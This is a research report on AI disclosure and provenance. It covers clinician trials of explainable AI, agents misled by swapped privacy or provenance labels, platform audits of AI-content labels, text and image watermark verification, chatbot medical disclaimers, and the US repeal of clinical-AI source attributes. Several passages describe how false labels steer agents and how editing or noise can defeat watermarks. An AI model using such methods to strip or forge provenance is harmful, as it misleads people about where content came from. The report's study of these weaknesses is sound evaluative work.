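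Two studies on diagnosing melanoma, a skin cancer, differed on whether explaining an AI's advice improves clinicians' accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, AI advice raised clinicians' accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%, but explanations added no significant improvement. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised the accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% with AI advice alone to 82.7%. With explanations, 34 of them did better, 20 did worse and 22 did not change.

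For safety metadata, it matters more whether the extra information helps clinicians reject bad advice. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 JAMA study by asking 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases, some with advice from a deliberately biased AI model. The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI. The biased advice reduced it by 11.3 percentage points without an explanation and by 9.1 with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations highlighted parts of the chest X-ray, and to benefit from them a clinician would have had to notice that the model was relying on something irrelevant.

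None of these experiments tested a disclosure field that states the problem more directly, such as "model not validated for patients over 80", or gave clinicians the model's error rate for similar patients. Their results are a reason for caution about information that clinicians must interpret for themselves, but they don't show that a specific warning would fail.

In one field test, Weixin Liang and colleagues wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models on Hugging Face that had sparse cards or none, then tracked downloads. They found a moderate association between adding a card and higher weekly downloads. Better documentation may attract users, which would give developers a reason to write it. But downloads do not show whether people chose a more suitable model, and a card that plainly states a model's weaknesses could succeed by leading some people not to download it.

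### AI agents as readers

P3P showed that a browser will act on a false disclosure if it is programmed to. An AI agent, which uses a language model to choose and carry out steps in a task, could in principle check a disclosure against other information and notice a discrepancy.

*PrivacySkills* (2026) tested agents that had to choose between data sources. Each source had a description and a label rating how intrusive it would be to use. The researchers then swapped the labels on two sources, so that a confidential source appeared less intrusive than it was. On average, the agents then chose the confidential source more often, so the labels did more than remind them to respect privacy in general.

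The models behind this average differed widely. Two, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron-Cascade-2-30B-A3B, followed the labels whether they were right or wrong. Gemma-4-26B-A4B used the confidential source no more often with the swapped labels than with no labels. It seems to have used the labels when they agreed with the descriptions and ignored them otherwise. A company could therefore change how its system handles false disclosures just by switching models. Even a model like Gemma could not catch a false label if the description was also false.

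Provenance can also influence an agent too little. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) used 450 tasks, including one in which an agent had to choose between an active credit number and an expired one. The researchers gave four models the same information, marked either as trusted and current or as untrusted and out of date. The models responded to the marks, but information from an untrusted source could still increase their preference for an action it supported. A policy of filtering by source reduced this influence but left much of it.

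In a chain of agents, each may see only the previous agent's summary. *LaunderBench* (2026) gives the example of a research agent that reports a town's founding date as "widely documented", although every page it found goes back to one anonymous forum post whose author admitted to guessing. A second agent that received only the summary would have no reason to doubt the date. The benchmark tests whether agents account for such shared origins, and whether one agent can pass on an explicit conclusion about provenance that keeps cheaper agents later in the chain from overstating the evidence.

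The researchers in these tests wrote the labels and source markers themselves. No published experiment appears to have given an agent or an ordinary software pipeline real C2PA manifests or HL7 provenance records and measured whether its decisions improved. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on recording what agents do, found no benchmark that covers the complete provenance chain. An experiment with real records would be fairly cheap. A pharmacy software company could run the same thousand discharge notes through its system three times, with the medication-check field correct, then missing, then false, and count the wrong prescriptions that got through each time.

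## Audits of marking and labelling on live AI services and platforms

In experiments, researchers add the label themselves. On a live service, a company has to mark its output, and a platform has to detect the mark and show users a label. Auditors usually test this by generating images with commercial tools, posting them and counting the labels that appear. These counts don't measure whether the labels help people judge the images, and the experiments had mixed results on that question.

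### Which image generators write a mark

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 widely used image generators before any EU marking duty applied. Ten belonged to companies that run their own models, such as OpenAI and Google. Another 30 were popular apps and websites, mostly built on other companies' models, and the last ten ran on Hugging Face.

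The researchers made at least two images with each system. One prompt asked for "A PhD student", and the other for a deepfake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They searched the files for metadata, C2PA data and any watermark with a public detector. They also read each system's documentation and available code.

Of the 50 systems audited, 19 (38%) used machine-readable marks. Five of the 19 marked only some of their images, so 14 systems (28%) marked them consistently. Marks were used by eight of the ten systems from companies with their own models, compared with 11 of the other 40. One reason for the gap is that a company's mark does not automatically carry over when another business builds an app on its model. Many apps that used open models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs lacked the watermark that those developers' software can add.

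Only nine systems (18%) put a visible label on the deepfake. All nine labelled every image, and five let users remove the label, in some cases by paying for a subscription. A company that sells unlabelled images as a premium feature has a commercial reason not to make its labels harder to remove. The published version of the study, *Missing the Mark* (2026), gives the same two percentages.

### What the platforms label

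Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, carried out the first broad audit of platforms in October 2025. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app tool. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and described labelling as a work in progress.

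In March 2026, Indicator repeated the audit with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October, although a different mix of generators could explain part of the change.

The next audit covered the public detectors that California's law and the EU's Code of Practice call for. After the new rules took effect on 2 August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS ran 243 tests across 13 companies that appeared large enough for California's law to cover. The auditors could not find a dedicated public detector for seven of the companies. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every image from its own generator.

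According to EBU (2026), the association of European public broadcasters, OpenAI's detector did not accept video. EBU also cites a Reuters test from July in which Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal. People often crop pictures before sharing them, so a detector that fails on cropped images will miss many of the copies users want to check.

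The most thorough audit since August is *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026). On 21 September, the researchers used ten popular tools to make 17 photorealistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. They posted the files from new accounts on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and checked for labels 24 hours later. The platforms had labelled 36 of 59 uploads (61%).

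| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |

The September samples are small and include more generators, so the rises for TikTok and YouTube could easily be due to the choice of files. Instagram's rise is probably too large to explain that way. Instagram labelled everything from OpenAI and Google in September, which suggests that Meta had begun to read signals it previously ignored.

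Results also varied by generator. The platforms labelled all seven uploads from Google's Gemini and six of seven from Grok, but only one of seven from Kling AI, a Chinese video and image generator. All the files except the two from Luma contained a machine-readable signal. Luma's files account for five of the 23 missing labels, so in the other 18 cases the platform showed no label even though the file contained a signal.

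These files went straight from the generator to the platform, but ordinary posts may have been edited, screenshotted or deliberately stripped of the signals. To see how platforms handle ordinary posts, the same researchers collected 10,722 public posts in late August, using keywords such as "flood", "war" and "trump" and terms about AI. They checked a random sample of 500 by hand. Among the 400 found through the political and security keywords, they identified 43 deepfakes, of which 14 (33%) had a platform label. With so few cases, the true labelling rate for such deepfakes could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 48%.

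The deepfakes the researchers identified across the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views. The researchers counted a post as generated only when they saw clear signs of it, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts that they had not identified as generated had an AI label from the platform. They could not check their labelling rates against the platforms' reports, because the DSA Transparency Database has no filter for labelling decisions.

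Labels on advertising seem to be much rarer. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) describes a study by Resemble AI of Facebook and Instagram advertisements from 509 brands. Resemble AI sells detection software, so it benefits from reports of undisclosed AI, and its flags may include false alarms. But even if half the flags were wrong, only about 0.1% of the AI advertisements would have disclosed AI use.

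The EU's grace period for older systems ended only a few days ago, on 2 December, and no systematic audit appears to have come out since. The September results predate that deadline, so they include generators that did not yet have to mark anything under EU law.

### How one picture loses its label

Suppose someone generates a picture of a flooded street and posts it on several platforms. The first possible failure is that the generator doesn't mark the picture. An app built on an open model might skip marking, as most of the smaller systems did in the 2025 study.

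Even when a generator marks its output, the platform may not read the format it uses. IPTC (2026) analysed Indicator's March results and found that this explained many of the missing labels. Meta's generator put the code for AI origin only in the IPTC field, while OpenAI and Google put the same code inside a C2PA manifest. OpenAI and Google also used different versions of C2PA, and Pinterest could read only the simpler version, which OpenAI used.

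| Generator | Where it recorded AI origin | Platforms that recognised it | Platforms that apparently did not read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | C2PA, simpler version | LinkedIn, Pinterest, YouTube | Instagram |
| Google | C2PA, more complex version | LinkedIn | Pinterest, Instagram |
| Meta | IPTC field | Pinterest; Instagram for some images | LinkedIn, TikTok, YouTube |

If Meta's tool had made the flood picture, LinkedIn would have shown it without a label even though the file was clearly marked as AI-generated. In the table, LinkedIn and Pinterest both reached 67%, but LinkedIn recognised OpenAI and Google and missed Meta, while Pinterest recognised OpenAI and Meta and missed Google. IPTC proposes that generators write both formats, which would take little work because they would only have to put the same code in two places.

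*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that nine platforms, including Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube, said they looked for signals embedded in AI content. In March, those four missed images that contained a standard signal, a problem their stated policies would not have revealed.

The mark can also disappear when the platform processes the file. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues downloaded their September posts where they could and found that the platforms had removed most of the original metadata. Someone who saved the flood picture from one platform and posted it on another would usually upload a file with no metadata about its origin. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI label into downloaded files. The signals that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools detect generally survived, but a platform can use a watermark only if it has access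 to the right detector.

Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that platforms sometimes read the mark and use the data internally without displaying it. Other platforms put the label where few people look. *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms* (Kuipers, 2025) studied more than 12,000 videos with AI-related hashtags and found most of YouTube's labels in places such as the expanded description. In the August 2026 posts, 82% of YouTube's AI labels were visible directly on the video, compared with 60% of Instagram's. An auditor who counts every label will therefore overstate how many a person scrolling through a feed could see.

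Kuipers also found that YouTube often labelled videos that did not meet YouTube's criteria for a label. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal when a platform had labelled human-made work as AI-generated. Audits that upload only AI content can't detect this error, so a platform that labelled every post would score 100%.

### How often a lost record can be recovered

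If a picture's C2PA manifest has been stripped, software can look for the stored copy using either a watermark or a fingerprint, a code computed from how the picture looks and matched against a registry. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) compared openly available methods of both kinds. It tested 12 watermarking methods against 32 routine changes, such as compression, resizing and cropping, and 35 fingerprinting methods against a wider range of changes.

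The best fingerprinting methods recognised up to 75.5% of altered images, but their training data was licensed only for non-commercial use. The best method that a company could freely use recognised 65.0%. In a separate test that applied watermarks and fingerprints to the same altered copies, at least one of the two succeeded for 69% of images, and software would have failed to recover the record for the rest.

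The fingerprint figures assume a limit of one false match per ten million comparisons. The limit has to be this strict because each search compares the picture with every item in the registry. Even at this limit, a search of ten million items would produce one false match on average (10⁷ × 10⁻⁷). A looser limit would recover more pictures but would also match more of them to the wrong record.

Watermark detectors can also flag unmarked images. The standard detector for TrustMark, an open watermark, reported a mark on 5.9% to 15.3% of images that had none, depending on the variant. Suppose a platform ran it on 10,000 images, 1,000 of them watermarked, and it detected all 1,000. It would also flag between 531 and 1,377 of the 9,000 unmarked images, so roughly 35% to 58% of its flags would be wrong. Kazempourradi and colleagues recommend checking for the specific identifier one expects instead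 of for any mark. This works for a company looking for its own images, but a platform usually does not know which identifier to expect.

Watermarking can also interfere with fingerprinting. For 62.0% of images, adding a watermark changed the picture enough that one open fingerprint (ISCC) no longer matched the original. A company that uses both should therefore compute the fingerprint after it adds the watermark.

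This comparison of open methods did not include Google's SynthID, which OpenAI now also uses for images. The benchmark tested watermarks against ordinary processing, which is much easier to withstand than a deliberate attack. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite a proof that adding noise to an image and then reconstructing it can remove invisible watermarks of this kind.

### Can outsiders check a text watermark?

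An auditor can post an image and see whether a label appears. Text watermarks are harder to audit because the detector needs the provider's secret key. In *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, Byrne (2026) reported for EUobserver that large companies were struggling to let people check whether their tools had written a text. The article came out on the day the EU's grace period ended. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who used to work at OpenAI, welcomed the law but was disappointed that the public had no effective detectors.

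*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) argues that this lack of access is the main failure of the current system. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that every Claude model released after 2 August would watermark all its text by default, using a method based on Google's SynthID-Text. Users complained that the watermark would worsen the output, especially code, and might secretly identify them. Anthropic said that the watermark had no practical effect on quality and contained no identifying information. Nemecek and colleagues sort these claims by what it would take to settle them.

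Anyone can test some of the claims, such as Anthropic's statement that it inserted no hidden characters, which outside inspection of the text has supported. The effect on quality is harder to establish because outsiders would need matching outputs from Claude with and without the watermark. Nemecek and colleagues instead tested the open version of SynthID-Text on two openly available models. For prose, the watermark made no more difference than changing the random seed, the number that determines which of several possible answers a model gives. For code, correctness fell by three points on one model and by too little to measure on the other, while detection was barely better than chance. These results make Anthropic's claim about prose plausible, but Anthropic may use different settings.

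Outside experiments cannot settle whether the watermark identifies users. The published method puts no user information in the text, but a company could give each customer a different key and later trace a text to a customer by finding the key that matches. The output would look the same to everyone else. Only an auditor with access to the company's key management could rule this out, and no accredited body yet does such audits. Nemecek and colleagues also call for providers to disclose their settings, release matched outputs, follow a shared test protocol and make their detectors work together.

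*AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem* (Hof, 2026) shows why shared detection matters. If 100 companies offer the same open model and each uses its own key, a reader may have to consult 100 detectors. This would be slow and unreliable. If each detector wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked texts, and the errors were independent, at least one detector would flag 63% of human-written texts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

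Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, are more optimistic about verification. They accept that no text watermark can withstand every attempt to remove it, but argue that a provider can state how well its watermark works under specified conditions and let auditors check that claim. Before release, the provider would issue a certificate giving error rates for each text length, language and kind of editing it had tested. The detector would return a signed report with one of three results: watermark supported, not supported or inconclusive. The provider would recalibrate the detector while it was in use.

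Their mathematics shows why the certificate would have to cover editing. The detector gives each token a score that depends on the token itself and on a few tokens before it. If an editor replaces each token with probability δ, and the score depends on h earlier tokens, the share of scores that keep their signal is

(1 − δ)^(h + 1)

SynthID-Text generally scores each token using the four before it, so replacing one token can spoil five scores. If an editor replaces 10% of tokens, 59% of the scores (0.9⁵) keep their signal. The detector cannot separate these from the spoiled scores, so the average signal falls to 59% of its original strength. Equally strong evidence then requires about 2.9 times as much text, because the length needed grows with the inverse square of the signal strength. If 20% of tokens change, it requires about 9.3 times as much.

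Suppose a detector needed at least 200 tokens, the length above which the EU Code calls for a watermark, to identify an unedited text. It would then need about 570 tokens if 10% of them had been changed, and about 1,860 if 20% had. A physician who carefully corrected a short discharge note could easily make the result "inconclusive". That result would be accurate, and far better than "no watermark", which would leave the reader to assume that a person wrote the note.

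The proposal answers part of the objection from Nemecek and colleagues. An auditor with access to the detector could test the stated error rates without seeing the secret key. But the certificate would not show whether each customer had a different key. Until an independent auditor repeats the tests, the error rates are the provider's own claims. Delbianco and colleagues have tested their method only in a small simulation.

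Even a perfect watermark detector would not show who wrote a text. If a physician writes a note and asks Claude to correct the grammar, the corrected note may contain the watermark. Anthropic acknowledges this, and nobody outside the company can yet measure how often it happens.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

Chatbots have also given warnings that no marking law required. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often models' answers included a disclaimer that the model was not qualified to give medical advice. In early 2025 they put 500 common patient questions to models from 2022 to 2025, asking each question three times.

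| Year of model | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the starting point is uncertain. That model included disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, where a mistake can be just as dangerous.

The researchers also asked models to interpret mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions. They report that the share of outputs with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The second figure is hard to reconcile with their results for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a 2025 model that gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type of image. The decline is clearer within OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose disclaimer rate for mammograms fell from 11.7% in the May 2024 version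 to 1.7% in the August version and zero in the November version. A hospital that tested the May version and relied on its warnings would have lost them within six months, even though the model's name had not changed.

Sharma and colleagues could not determine why the disclaimers declined. Models that interpreted images more accurately tended to give fewer of them, so developers may have thought them less necessary. Developers may instead have wanted smoother answers. Removing the warnings would be reasonable if harmful errors had become as rare as the warnings, but the study did not test this.

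The decline also depends on what counts as a disclaimer. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor, which other researchers have found to be common. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* used a much broader definition. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models, and *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* examined 300 answers about low back pain.

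| Study | What the researchers counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, 2025 models | Statement that the model is not qualified | 0.97% |
| *Curbside Chatbots* | Statement that the model is not qualified | 11% |
| *Curbside Chatbots* | Advice to consult a professional | 85% |
| *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns* | Any disclaimer or referral | 99% |
| *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation* | Health disclaimer | 82.8% for text; 28% with images |

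Chatbots' medical answers now rarely include the disclaimer "I am not a doctor", but they still often include the advice "see a doctor", which is more useful because it gives the patient something to do. Companies still differ greatly. *Curbside Chatbots* found the disclaimer in 91% of Qwen 3.5 Plus's answers, and found no clear pattern across model families or generations. When each company decides for itself whether to warn, a patient can't infer much from the absence of a warning.

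Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer on every answer, with wording that reflects the seriousness of the case. If a regulator required a disclaimer, an auditor could easily confirm that it was there, but the same sentence on every answer would be boilerplate. Sharma and colleagues found more disclaimers on high-risk images than on low-risk ones. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested the link with harm more directly, using ten fictional eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, there was almost no correlation between how often its answers to a case included a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful.

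## The US rule on structured disclosures for clinical AI, 2025 to 2026

No law stopped chatbot companies from dropping their medical disclaimers, but since January 2025 a US rule has required certified health record software to show 31 facts, called source attributes, about each predictive tool that its developer supplies with it. The requirement ends on 28 December 2026. The federal office that wrote the requirement said it had no public evidence that anyone had used the attributes. Critics replied that the main readers had always been the hospital committees that buy and monitor AI, not clinicians at the bedside.

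### What the software had to show

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, runs the certification programme. Developers join voluntarily, but nearly all non-federal acute care hospitals in the US use certified software (California Department of Justice, 2026). ONC applied the disclosure duty to any predictive tool that a developer offered as part of its certified product, even a tool built by another company.

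ONC first proposed 14 attributes for predictive tools and settled on 31, in nine groups, according to *ONC Steps Into AI Regulation* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin. The table applies them to a hypothetical tool that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

| Group | Attributes | Example for a sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Developer and funder; a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of sepsis within six hours |
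| Purpose | 4 | Adult inpatients; prompts a nurse or physician to assess the patient |
| Uses to avoid | 2 | Not for children; less reliable after major surgery |
| Development data and inputs | 4 | Records from three large urban hospitals; age and sex among the inputs |
| Fairness in development | 2 | Developer compared error rates between ethnic groups and adjusted the model |
| External validation | 4 | A university tested the tool at two other hospitals |
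| Measured performance | 5 | Finds 70% of sepsis cases in the developer's data, 55% in the external test |
| Monitoring in use | 4 | Developer reviews accuracy every six months; no results yet from this hospital |
| Updates | 2 | New version every year; faults corrected within 30 days |

Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University had already published a standard one-page label for clinical AI, called "Model Facts", in 2020, using a sepsis model as their example. They designed it for the clinicians who would use the model, and it summarised what the model did, how well it had performed, how to use it and when not to.

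A committee at a small rural hospital could learn from the invented entries above that the developer trained the alert on patients unlike the hospital's own, and that the alert found fewer cases when someone else tested it. The committee might then choose another product or run the alert silently for a few months before letting it interrupt nurses.

In a 2021 study that the California letter cites, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested Epic's widely used sepsis model at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays. Epic later overhauled the model. Those figures came from an independent test rather than a disclosure, and ONC's rule did not require developers to commission one. Developers could state that information was unavailable for some attributes, including external validation. Even that entry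 would be useful to a committee, which would then know that the hospital needed to do its own test.

The attributes were only partly machine-readable, because the headings were fixed but the entries were plain-language descriptions. Users could reach these "via direct display, drill down, or link out", according to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association. A program could not reliably pick out, for example, the sepsis alerts tested in rural hospitals. The episode therefore tested standardised documents for people, and is little evidence of how well software would use coded fields.

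### The reasons for the repeal

In December 2025, ONC proposed to abolish the attributes, which had been in force for less than a year. It also proposed to end a related requirement that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools. It gave its reasons in the Federal Register (2025).

One reason was political. ONC had cited two executive orders on AI and racial equity when it adopted the attributes, and President Trump revoked both in January 2025. In a new order, he told agencies to revise or rescind actions that conflicted with a policy of American dominance in AI. ONC acknowledged that it had first proposed the attributes more than six months before one of the revoked orders, but said many of its assumptions had matched that order's goals.

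ONC also argued that the attributes had not worked. Developers had reported that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to engage with them. ONC added that it had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or modified an attribute. It said it also had no public evidence that the attributes had improved patient care, for example by leading a hospital to remove a deficient algorithm or test one on local data. It concluded that its original assumption, that hospitals and clinicians would value this information when deciding whether to adopt or use a tool, "was incorrect".

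Based on that assumption, ONC had estimated that using the attributes to choose more sensitive sepsis models would save up to $3 billion over ten years. It now said it understood that these benefits were not being realised. Developers had also complained that technology companies outside the certification programme could sell similar AI without meeting the same requirements, and that the rules held back innovation.

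ONC published the final rule on 26 October 2026. Nonalgorithmic's blog post on the repeal, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), reports ONC as saying that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. According to the post, ONC also said that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), presents the wider package as a way to give developers more time for their customers' specific needs.

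ONC estimates that the package will save $108.1 million a year, or $1.55 billion in present value if the savings continue indefinitely (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The estimate covers all 14 certification criteria that the rule removes and seven that it revises, so the attributes account for only part of the savings. The upper estimate of the benefit for sepsis, $3 billion over ten years, is $300 million a year. If hospitals had achieved 36% of that, the benefit would have roughly equalled the savings from the entire package. The comparison is crude, because both figures are forecasts and the savings go to developers while the benefits would have gone mainly to hospitals and patients. But it shows that an effect far smaller than the upper estimate could still have justified the attributes, and a small effect is hard to notice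 unless someone measures it.

### What the finding about clinicians rests on

The proposal's only source for its statement that clinicians lack time for the attributes is an April 2025 letter to ONC from the EHR Association, which represents companies that make electronic health records. The letter, sent about three and a half months after the requirement took effect, listed rules the association wanted ONC to cut. The developers talk to clinicians regularly, so their reports may well be accurate. But they also had to pay for the attributes, and ONC cited no usage logs that anyone could use to check the reports.

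Nonalgorithmic's account of the final rule does not include figures on how often clinicians opened the cards either. The EHR Association (2026) welcomed the final rule and was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations, but its short statement does not mention the attributes.

The proposal shows that developers can supply usage data. For another feature, which helps clinicians merge medication lists from different providers, ONC cited test results from three large developers. Epic's customers had used it to reconcile 66 million medications, and clinicians using Oracle's software were rejecting 2.69 million external medications a month. ONC took these figures as evidence that the feature was well enough established for developers to keep it without a mandate. For the source attributes, ONC treated a lack of public evidence as a reason for repeal, but the proposal does not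 mention asking developers for equivalent counts.

Low use at the bedside is nonetheless very plausible. A nurse who gets a sepsis alert must decide within minutes whether to examine the patient, and a description of the training data would seldom change that decision. Explanations of AI advice also had mixed results in the experiments with clinicians. Even the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), which opposed the repeal, accepted that physicians may not always look at the information. In its comments, AMIA (2026) said its physician members would still distrust a tool if they could not find out how its developer had trained it.

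### Who was supposed to read the attributes

A large majority of public comments opposed the removal, according to Nonalgorithmic, and some argued that ONC had focused on the wrong readers. AMIA, which has more than 6,000 members, said transparency generally supports AI governance in health systems, where a committee evaluates tools and issues guidance to staff. It said health systems already request model cards from current and prospective vendors when they consider adopting AI.

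This is the best argument against the repeal, because use by committees would look very different in the data from use by clinicians. If a hospital has 20 predictive tools and each member of a five-person committee opens every card twice a year, the cards are opened 200 times. If the tools also produce 500,000 alerts a year, openings equal 0.04% of alerts. An analyst looking only at that rate might conclude that nobody reads the cards, even though the committee would have reviewed every tool in the hospital. Use of safety data sheets shows the same split between specialists and everyone else.

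According to ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), certified software had to let "a limited set of identified users" activate decision-support tools. This suggests that ONC expected administrators to read the disclosures and choose tools for everyone else.

But Nonalgorithmic goes too far in claiming that clinicians were never the main audience. Just before the requirement took effect, ONC published a leaflet, *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), in which it urged clinicians to tell their leaders and software developers to "show me the source attributes!" The Duke label had also been for clinicians. ONC did consider administrators in its proposal, where it said it lacked evidence of use by them as well as by doctors and nurses. The critics still needed to show that committees had used the attributes.

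### Did hospitals use them?

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, drew on an inquiry into hospitals' use of commercial algorithms that his office had begun in August 2022. Many hospitals said they relied on vendors' assurances that tools were ethical and unbiased. They generally knew little about how vendors had built their models, because the vendors treated important details as proprietary. Some had removed race from the data but reported no internal check of whether this reduced bias.

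These answers show why a committee might want source attributes. They are weaker evidence that committees used the attributes, because the inquiry began more than two years before the attributes became available and the letter does not separate answers given before then from those given after.

The letter also cites a 2019 study of an algorithm that selected patients for extra care by using healthcare costs as a measure of medical need. Black patients tended to have lower costs because they had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. An accurate description of the output might have exposed this fault even if a list of inputs did not, because a committee that read "predicted healthcare cost" could have asked whether cost was a fair measure of illness.

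Surveys show that people want this kind of information. In March 2025 the Coalition for Health AI surveyed its members, including health systems and technology companies, and about 90% of the more than 150 responses rated AI transparency as important. AMIA cites an American Medical Association survey in which 78% of physicians said information about how an AI tool's performance is monitored would be useful, and 72% said the same of performance and validation data. But people often say they value information they never look up, and members of a coalition for responsible health AI are especially likely to favour transparency.

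Some evidence suggests that institutions built the attributes into their procedures. California's letter reports that the Coalition for Health AI had introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of a guide to clinical AI, includes the source attributes in its checklist for hospitals taking on a new tool. It also says that ONC's requirement led several major academic medical centres to adopt the model card format in their AI governance programmes. Academic centres have more specialists than most hospitals, so they probably give a favourable picture. Even where a hospital requests a card, its committee could file it and approve the tool regardless.

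Neither California nor AMIA named a hospital that had rejected, restricted or retested a tool because of something in its source attributes. AMIA wrote that there was not enough empirical evidence to determine how effective the attributes were. It concluded that ONC should keep them until the evidence existed, and asked which literature review or evaluation method ONC had used to judge them ineffective. ONC largely agreed with AMIA that little was known, but disagreed about whether the requirement should continue in the meantime.

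AMIA had a good reason for waiting, because developers had already done the work needed to meet the requirement and a repeal could save only the cost of keeping the attributes up to date. ONC could reply that this cost recurs with every new tool and version, and that regulators who keep every unproven requirement will accumulate many of them. California proposed revising the cards if providers found them hard to use. ONC could have revised them by, for example, dropping the display for clinicians and keeping a fuller record for committees, which would have fit the evidence on bedside use better than removing both.

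### What hospitals lose

From 28 December, a hospital that wants the 31 attributes will have to ask for them. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write them into purchase contracts and to require them again with every model update. A large hospital group could probably insist on these terms. AMIA warned that developers might charge extra for features that certification no longer requires, and that smaller organisations might be unable to afford them.

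ONC accepted a similar argument about privacy and security. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026) explains that ONC had proposed to remove all 13 privacy and security certification criteria but kept them after most commenters objected. Providers had warned that they would have to verify the features themselves, and small and rural providers feared that they lacked the bargaining power to get those features into contracts. Gayed, who writes for investors and supports the repeal, thinks it is sensible to treat security differently from a vendor's explanation of its AI, because buyers cannot easily verify security, while the market can handle the explanations. This distinction is weaker than Gayed suggests, because buyers can't easily verify what data a vendor used to train a sepsis alert either.

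The FDA and the discrimination rule will fill only part of the gap. Many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, and AMIA says that recent FDA guidance has narrowed its oversight further. The discrimination rule requires providers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or disability as an input. The source attributes gave providers that information directly. Hospitals will still have the legal duty but may have to negotiate with each vendor for the information they need to meet it.

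### What data would have settled it

ONC could have collected most of the necessary evidence while the requirement was in force:

- **Access by role.** Software can log when someone opens a card and whether that person is a nurse, a physician or a member of the AI committee. Openings in the months before a purchase matter more than the number per alert.
- **Decisions.** A sample of hospitals could have recorded each tool they considered, what they decided, and whether an attribute led them to reject it, restrict it or test it locally.
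- **Completeness and accuracy.** Reviewers could have counted how many entries were missing, vague or marked as unavailable, then compared the performance figures with results from hospitals using the tools.
- **Effects on patients.** If ONC had introduced the attributes in stages, researchers could have compared the sepsis alerts that hospitals chose with and without them, and how many cases those alerts missed.

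The last comparison would have been the most difficult. All developers faced the same deadline, 31 December 2024, so, as with hospital price files, there was no obvious comparison group. Sepsis deaths also depend on staffing, infections and much else, so a study would have needed many hospitals. The effect on the choice of tools would have appeared sooner, and ONC could have measured it within a year or two.

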